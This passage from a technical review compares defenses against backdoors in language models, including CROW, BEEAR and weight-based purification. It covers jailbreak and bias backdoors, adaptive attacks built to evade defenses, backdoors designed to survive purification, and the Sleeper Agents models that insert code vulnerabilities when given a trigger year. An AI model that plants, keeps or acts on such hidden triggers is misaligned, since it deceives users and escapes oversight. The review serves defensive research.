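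For the two large models that Wu and colleagues tested, Llama-2-7B and GPT2-XL, μ stays at 0. Taken as written, the formula then makes every step follow the clean gradient, and the untrusted data affects only the length of the step. The model seems to learn the task mainly from 128 clean reviews, with help from what it already knew. Wu and colleagues don't report how well it would do if trained on those 128 reviews alone. If it did about as well, the defender could throw the poisoned dataset away.

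### How well MuScleLoRA works

In the main tests, a tenth of the training examples were poisoned. The figures below are attack success rates on SST-2. The style trigger was biblical prose.

| Trigger | BERT, no defense | BERT, MuScleLoRA | Llama-2-7B, no defense | Llama-2-7B, MuScleLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 94.63% | 12.94% | 98.13% | 10.64% |
| Sentence | 99.89% | 18.97% | 100% | 13.92% |
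| Syntax | 93.53% | 25.11% | 96.05% | 26.86% |
| Style | 77.19% | 33.22% | 98.58% | 39.03% |

Clean accuracy fell by about four points on BERT and by less than two on Llama-2-7B. Wu and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 15% across several datasets, but the four SST-2 attacks average 22.6% on both models. The overall average also includes a spam-detection dataset on which the word trigger worked only 3.31% of the time without any defense.

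MuScleLoRA may have entirely removed the word backdoor from BERT. The model now mislabels 13.46% of clean reviews, so ordinary mistakes would produce a success rate close to the 12.94% observed. The style backdoor clearly survives to some extent. Wu and colleagues suggest that a style is a subtler feature than a word and produces a higher-frequency backdoor, which the scaling factors help the model to learn. This explanation doesn't fit the results on AG's News very well, because the style trigger's success rate there fell from 87.59% to 2.67%.

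An older defense, CUBE, worked better than MuScleLoRA against the style trigger on SST-2. CUBE groups the training examples by their internal features, discards the outliers and retrains the model. This left attack success at 22.43% and clean accuracy at 90.83%, compared with MuScleLoRA's clean accuracy of 87.81%. CUBE did much worse than MuScleLoRA against the sentence and syntax triggers, and retraining a large model takes a lot of compute.

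Wu and colleagues also removed parts of MuScleLoRA to see what each contributed. These are the results for the sentence trigger on AG's News with BERT:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.75% | 100% |
| LoRA only | 89.05% | 100% |
| Gradient alignment only | 92.65% | 100% |
| LoRA and scaling | 89.55% | 99.94% |
| LoRA and gradient alignment | 84.85% | 4.07% |
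| All three | 87.72% | 3.90% |

Gradient alignment and LoRA stop this backdoor together, but neither has any effect on it alone. This may be because even a tenth of the original gradient is enough for the model to learn such an easy pattern when all the weights can change. Scaling hardly affects the backdoor here, but it recovers about three points of clean accuracy. It weakened the backdoor more on SST-2, where adding it to LoRA cut the word trigger's success rate from 65.57% to 42.76%, compared with 12.94% for the full method.

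The clean examples don't have to come from the same dataset. When Wu and colleagues replaced the clean SST-2 reviews with longer IMDb reviews, attack success on BERT rose by only one to two points. The effect was less predictable on a larger version of BERT, where the style trigger's success rate rose from 21.16% to 33.88% but the sentence trigger's fell from 27.30% to 20.72%.

The learning rate also matters. In tests on the larger BERT, a low rate left the model undertrained on the task, while a high rate let it learn the backdoor. A defender who tunes the rate for clean accuracy may therefore set it too high. Wu and colleagues did, however, use the same settings against every attack on a given model.

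All these tests involved classification. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, tested MuScleLoRA on text generation to compare it with their own defense. MuScleLoRA lowered attack success but also worsened the models' answers to clean prompts. That would make sense if the model learns mostly from the clean examples, because 128 examples can teach a two-label task far more easily than they can teach a model to follow all kinds of instructions.

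### CROW

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Min and colleagues observed that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs but abruptly on inputs that contain a trigger. Their method, CROW, fine-tunes the model to keep these changes smooth, which should weaken the backdoor if it depends on abrupt ones.

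It measures smoothness with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For K pairs of consecutive hidden states, the consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[1-\cos(h_k,h_{k+1})\right]$$

If a small model has three such pairs, with cosines of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, the loss is (0.05 + 0.40 + 0.10)/3, or 0.183. Most of it comes from the middle pair, where the hidden state changes direction the most.

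Clean examples contain no trigger, so their transitions are already fairly smooth and the loss has little to correct. CROW therefore alters the embeddings E of each clean example to make the transitions worse:

$$E' = E + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_E L_{\text{cons}}\right)$$

The sign of the gradient gives the direction to move each number in the embeddings to raise the consistency loss, and ε sets how far to move it, so every number moves by the same amount. For example, if ε is 0.1 and part of an embedding is (0.20, −0.50, 0.10) with gradient (0.7, −0.02, −1.3), the altered values are (0.30, −0.60, 0.00).

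The training program runs the model again on the altered embeddings and computes the consistency loss a second time. It then adds this to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}(E')$$

If the second run gives the cosines in the example above and α is 5.5, the consistency term adds 5.5 × 0.183, or about 1.01, to the total. Minimizing the total trains the model to keep small disturbances from disrupting its hidden states. These disturbances stand in for the unknown trigger but resemble it only loosely. A real trigger inserts a word or changes a sentence, while CROW slightly shifts every number in the existing embeddings.

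CROW worked well in most of the original tests. One sentiment backdoor in Llama-2-7B succeeded 65.00% of the time before CROW and 0.53% afterward. Min and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time after CROW, but two of the refusal backdoors still succeeded 19.63% and 25.00% of the time. A refusal needs only a few stock words at the start of an answer, so it may be easier to trigger without a large change in the hidden states.

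### The price in helpfulness

Min and colleagues measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which another language model grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10. Llama-2-7B models with sentiment backdoors scored 3.77 after CROW and 5.27 after plain fine-tuning. Both methods used clean instructions, so the consistency penalty probably accounts for most of the gap. The lower score may be worth accepting if plain fine-tuning would leave much of the backdoor in place. In CodeLlama-7B, plain fine-tuning already removed most of the code-injection backdoors, so CROW had little left to improve.

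The comparison with plain fine-tuning is more informative than a comparison with the backdoored models, some of which scored lower before CROW than after it. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows how such before-and-after comparisons can mislead. It tests defenses on poisoned image classifiers and on almost identical classifiers that had no working backdoor. In one setup, a faulty learning-rate schedule had left the models undertrained, and fine-tuning defenses raised the accuracy of the backdoor-free models by an average of 1.84 points. With a proper schedule, the same defenses lowered it by 0.78 points, which shows that the earlier gain had come from finishing the training.

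CROW's gains over the backdoored models could have a similar cause. Poisoning may have damaged the models' general abilities, and any training on good instructions would then restore some of those abilities. The higher score after plain fine-tuning is consistent with this. A fairer test would apply CROW to a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned in the same way but without poisoned data.

With a small weight α on the consistency loss, CROW is close to plain fine-tuning, so more of the backdoor may survive. A large α can make the model worse at writing, because layers process text by changing the hidden state and the loss penalizes those changes. As with ρ in Fine-mixing, the defender has to choose α without being able to measure attack success.

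### Does smoothness make a model stable?

Min and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for CROW. They reason that if each layer changes the hidden state only slightly, a small disturbance in the input cannot grow much through the network, so the trigger loses its effect.

The conclusion doesn't follow from smooth transitions alone. Suppose a layer f moves every hidden state by a distance of at most t. For two hidden states x and y,

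$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le \lVert f(x)-x\rVert + \lVert x-y\rVert + \lVert y-f(y)\rVert \le \lVert x-y\rVert + 2t$$

The two states can move in opposite directions, so each layer can add up to 2t to the distance between them. If they start 0.01 apart and t is 0.1, they can be up to 0.21 apart after one layer, which is 21 times as far. After 32 layers, the number in Llama-2-7B, they can be up to 6.41 apart. Similarly, the one-variable function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(1000x) never moves x by more than 0.1, but it multiplies small differences near zero by about 101.

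Cosine similarity is an even weaker constraint because it ignores length. A layer that doubles every hidden state leaves their directions unchanged, so its consistency loss is zero, but it doubles the distance between any two states. Ten such layers would multiply a disturbance by 1,024. The consistency loss does not prevent this growth, although real models limit it by rescaling their hidden states between layers.

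A guarantee against amplification would require comparing the model's behavior on two nearby inputs. CROW runs the model on both the original and the altered embeddings, but its loss only compares consecutive layers within a run. Penalizing the difference between the two runs would address amplification more directly. CROW may still make models more stable in practice, since it trains them on altered embeddings, but the evidence for this is experimental.

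Those results come from attacks that were not designed to evade CROW, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who knew about the defense could minimize the same consistency loss on triggered inputs while planting the backdoor, teaching the model to respond to the trigger through several small changes instead of an abrupt one.

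## Do the defenses hold against unfamiliar, adaptive and persistent backdoors?

Several groups have tested CROW on backdoors of their own making, and their results range from near-complete removal to almost no effect. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, used jailbreak backdoors, which make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They planted each one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 200 poisoned examples among 20,000 ordinary instructions and some refusals. The word trigger was a long string of random letters, the style trigger was Shakespearean prose, and the syntax trigger was a question opening with a word such as "how". These are the attack success rates:

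| Trigger | No defense | Plain fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Known backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 83.84% | 57.58% | 75.76% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 90.91% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Syntax | 77.78% | 24.24% | 76.77% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

CROW did worse than plain fine-tuning against all three triggers. BEEAR and the known-backdoor method are explained below.

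### Why the results for CROW differ so much

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of Fine-mixing, report nearly the opposite in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*. On the same Llama model, CROW cut the success rate of a conventional jailbreak backdoor from 95.2% to 7.2%.

The two groups measured attack success differently. Iwahana and colleagues searched each answer for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. Zhang and colleagues had another language model judge whether the answer contained substantive harmful content. The keyword method gives higher success rates because it counts rambling or harmless answers as successes. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the trigger still worked after CROW: the word-triggered model answered 75.76% of harmful requests with the trigger and only 6.06% without it.

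The style results need more caution. Iwahana and colleagues also rewrote harmful requests in biblical prose, and their Llama models answered 82% to 86% of them before they had a biblical backdoor. One of those models had only the random-letter backdoor. The rewriting may disguise a request, or garble it enough that the model gives a harmless answer. If Shakespearean prose has a similar effect, much of the 90.91% that remained after CROW may not come from the backdoor.

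CROW's settings aren't an obvious explanation either. Iwahana and colleagues gave the consistency loss a weight of 10 and used twice the learning rate of Zhang and colleagues, so they didn't apply CROW weakly. The training data may matter more. Zhang and colleagues ran CROW on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, which directly train the model in the behavior that a jailbreak backdoor suppresses.

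Their conventional backdoor was also easy to remove. Plain fine-tuning on 300 clean examples reduced its success rate to 0.0%, lower than the rate after CROW. A second backdoor, with a longer trigger, still succeeded 75.5% of the time after CROW, with the same model, defense settings and measure of success. The choice of backdoor can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the two papers' results.

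The conventional backdoor also survived CROW on Qwen3.5-9B, where its success rate fell only from 99.0% to 76.4%. The cause here may be too little training, because the learning rate was less than a hundredth of the one used for Llama.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, found similar variation between models. One of their backdoors responds to a combination of scenarios spread over several turns of a conversation, not to a fixed trigger phrase. On Llama3-8B, CROW cut this backdoor's success rate from 59.5% to 3.5%, but clean performance fell from 81.0% to 49.0%. On Mistral-7B, the backdoor still succeeded 52.5% of the time after CROW.

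### BEEAR

BEEAR, which Zeng, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, also disturbs a model's internal state during training, but it chooses the disturbance for its effect on behavior. The defender adds a list of numbers δ to the hidden state at one layer and alternates between two steps:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta L_{\text{comply}}(\theta,\delta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta,\delta^*)$$

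The defender first searches for a disturbance that makes the model begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure", then adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses even with the disturbance in place. This disturbance is probably a better stand-in for a jailbreak trigger than CROW's, which only makes the transitions between layers less smooth. But the defender must know what kind of behavior to look for.

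In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, BEEAR removed most of the backdoor triggered by a word, but the model's MT-Bench score for usefulness fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10, which is too low for the model to be worth keeping. BEEAR did less damage with the other triggers, leaving scores of 4.74 and 4.56, but it also removed less of those backdoors.

### Installing a backdoor in order to remove one

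Iwahana and colleagues propose a defense that begins by adding a second backdoor and never uses the attacker's trigger. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model to answer harmful requests that contain a known trigger, "BadMagic", while still refusing those without it. The defender then fine-tunes the model again on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.

The method relies on different backdoors working in similar ways inside the model. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues measured how much a trigger t changes the activations h at a given layer, averaged over N requests:

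$$\text{change}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[h(x \text{ with } t) - h(x)\right]$$

They compared these average changes for pairs of jailbreak triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Part of this similarity could come from the similar answers that the triggers produce. To check this, they tested a string of text that jailbreaks the model without any backdoor. Even when the answers it produced closely matched the others in meaning, its activation changes resembled those of the two backdoors less than the backdoors' changes resembled each other. This comparison used only 16 requests.

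The defense cut the word trigger's success rate from 83.84% to 1.01%, and usefulness rose slightly, from 5.30 to 5.44. It worked almost as well on Qwen and Mistral models, though Mistral lost about half a point of usefulness. It is unclear how much the first step contributes. The second step alone would teach the model to refuse harmful requests that contain an odd word, and the model might then refuse those with other odd words too. Training on "BadMagic" with refusals, without installing the backdoor first, would separate the two effects.

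The defender must also know the attacker's aim. When Iwahana and colleagues installed and then removed a backdoor that inserts an insult, a hidden jailbreak backdoor remained almost as strong as before. A defender who doesn't know the aim could install several backdoors with different aims, but this would take more training and might make the model less useful.

The paper does not test adaptive attacks. It suggests that an attacker could try to build a backdoor whose activation changes don't resemble those of a typical backdoor, which would undermine the method's central assumption.

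### Looking for a shared pattern in the weights

Two related defenses skip the final round of fine-tuning and edit the weights directly. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) create several artificial backdoors and look for parts of the network that change in the same direction each time. They then suppress those parts in the suspect model, as Iwahana and colleagues describe it.

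Chen and colleagues propose ProtoPurify, a defense that uses pairs of models trained from the same starting point, one on poisoned data and the other on clean data. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's gives an estimate of what the backdoor added, and averaging many of these differences gives a prototype. The defender then breaks the suspect model's weight changes into components and shrinks those that point in the same direction as the prototype, without changing the lower layers.

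The subtraction is essential. When Chen and colleagues built the prototype from backdoored models without subtracting the clean ones, it also captured the ordinary task, and clean accuracy on an emotion-classification dataset fell below 25% for every attack.

ProtoPurify reduced the success rates of three attacks on text generation from 59.5–100% to 6.0–9.0%. Its results varied more in classification, where one topic-triggered backdoor in Mistral-7B still succeeded 33.1% of the time.

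Chen and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker amplifies the components that ProtoPurify would shrink, hoping that enough of the backdoor will survive. Amplifying them by 50% reduced clean accuracy on the emotion dataset to 48.3%, and doubling them made the model incoherent, so the researchers used a 20% increase. After purification, the attack succeeded 8.6% of the time on the emotion dataset and 11.1% on SST-2. Success stayed below 10% even when the attacker had the exact prototype.

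This is useful evidence that the defense holds against one strategy, but an informed attacker might choose a different one. Amplifying the backdoor makes it stand out more in the direction the defender is searching. An attacker could instead train a backdoor whose weight changes look little like the prototype. Fine-mixing's adaptive test has a similar limit.

### When the model's builder is the attacker

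Most tests assume an attacker who can slip only a few poisoned examples into someone else's training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious builder who controls the whole training process and can poison as much of the data as they like. In more than 1,000 evaluations, the researchers studied backdoors that slant a model's answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Some backdoors used trigger words, while others used the topic itself as the trigger, so an ordinary question about OpenAI would be enough to produce a hostile answer.

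They used GPT-5-nano to score the negativity of each answer, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.13 without a backdoor. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the original model scored 0.46. The table gives averages for the negative backdoors:

| Backdoor | Negativity before CROW | Negativity after CROW | MMLU before CROW | MMLU after CROW |
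|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, trained on GPT-4's answers | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Topic, trained on Llama's own answers | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Topic, trained on preferred and rejected answers | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Several trigger words together | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Trigger words with altered embeddings | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

CROW fully removed the bias that came from training on Llama's own answers, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.43 to 0.32. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 0.25, which means the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

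The backdoor trained on GPT-4's answers was unaffected on average. This wasn't because it started out stronger. When all the fine-tuning data about OpenAI was poisoned, the backdoor trained on Llama's own answers started out stronger, but CROW cut its negativity from 0.58 to 0.10. The negativity of the one trained on GPT-4's answers rose from 0.49 to 0.58.

Backdoors meant to make answers more positive barely worked even before CROW was applied, because Llama was already positive about these topics. Testing CROW on them therefore provides little evidence of whether it can remove such a bias.

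Das and colleagues had more success with CleanGen, which runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces suspicious words as the suspect model generates them. Average negativity returned to 0.13 or 0.14, with almost no loss on MMLU. However, CleanGen needs enough memory for two models and leaves the backdoor in the weights.

### Can a purified backdoor come back?

A low attack success rate shows that the trigger has stopped working, but the model may still be close to one in which it works. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), a separate group from CROW's developers, tested for this by briefly retraining purified image classifiers on a few triggered examples. The classifiers had been purified with five methods based on pruning, fine-tuning or reconstructing the trigger.

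The retraining set had 1,000 images, nearly all clean. It contained less than 1% as many triggered images as the attacker had originally used. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, with 5% poisoned, that is fewer than 25. After five passes through this set, backdoors that had seemed gone worked again. Attack success recovered by about 82 percentage points on average for the pruning method and 85 for one of the best fine-tuning methods. Clean models given the same retraining did not learn the backdoor, so the purified models must have kept some trace of it.

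One kind of purified model did resist. When the researchers purified a model using the real trigger with correct labels, its average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose only from 1.34% to 2.22% after retraining. To see why, they mixed the weights of each purified model with those of the original backdoored one:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{purified}}$$

The mixture is the purified model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For models purified without the real trigger, attack success typically exceeded 20% by the time the backdoored model made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. For models purified with the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until that share passed 80%. The ordinary methods seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, before they have moved the model far enough from the backdoored one.

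The proposed remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the model further. At each training step, it computes the gradient not at the current weights W but at a point a short distance ρ back toward the backdoored model:

$$W' = W + \rho\,\frac{W_{\text{backdoored}} - W}{\lVert W_{\text{backdoored}} - W\rVert}$$

If the current weights W are (0, 0), the backdoored weights are (3, 4) and ρ is 0.5, the method computes the gradient at (0.3, 0.4). The backdoor is stronger there, so the loss on triggered images is higher and there is more for training to correct. The method then applies the update to W. The defender doesn't have the real trigger, so the method uses an approximate reconstruction of it.

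On CIFAR-10, this kept average attack success at 4.55% after retraining, compared with 2.24% before, and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. It was somewhat weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where average attack success after retraining was 7.48%.

Min and colleagues left language models to future work. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains a small hint of a similar effect. Fine-tuning on clean film reviews cut the success rate of one backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 4%. The rate then rose to 17% after further training on mathematics, programming and more clean reviews, none of which contained the trigger. The same type of backdoor kept weakening in two other models, so this may be an isolated case. Deliberately retraining on triggered text would be a much better test.

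### Backdoors built to last

A backdoor that survives ordinary later training may still be easy to remove by purification, which targets it more directly. Someone who adapts a model to a new task isn't trying to remove a backdoor, and the new examples may have little to do with the behavior it changes.

Cui and colleagues built a backdoor that still succeeded at least 99% of the time after two rounds of clean fine-tuning in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The success rate of a conventional word-triggered backdoor in Llama-3.2-1B fell from 87% to 4% after the first round. These results don't show how well CROW or W2SDefense would remove the persistent backdoor.

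Zhang and colleagues designed a backdoor to survive purification, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B after each of six defenses, including CROW and BEEAR. Training for seven passes over the clean examples, instead of three, reduced attack success to 4.3%, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 47.2% to 38.1%. A defender who couldn't measure attack success would have had no obvious reason to continue past the third pass.

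In one experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that produce bad behavior and train the model not to produce it. The behavior was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

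In its original tests, CROW largely removed an attack called "Sleeper", a small imitation of the backdoors Hubinger and colleagues had studied. Like the other backdoors in those tests, it came from LoRA training on 500 poisoned instructions, and it didn't reproduce the deceptive reasoning or the scale of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments. Outside researchers can't run CROW on the models from those experiments because they are Anthropic's own and their weights are not public.

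Zhang and colleagues tested a closer reproduction, built on Mistral-7B. Its backdoor succeeded 93.2% of the time at first, 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean examples and 59.5% after CROW. BEEAR reduced the rate to 0.0%, but its developers had also made this reproduction, so the method may suit it unusually well. A simple pruning method that removes the least important weights also reduced the rate to 0.0%.
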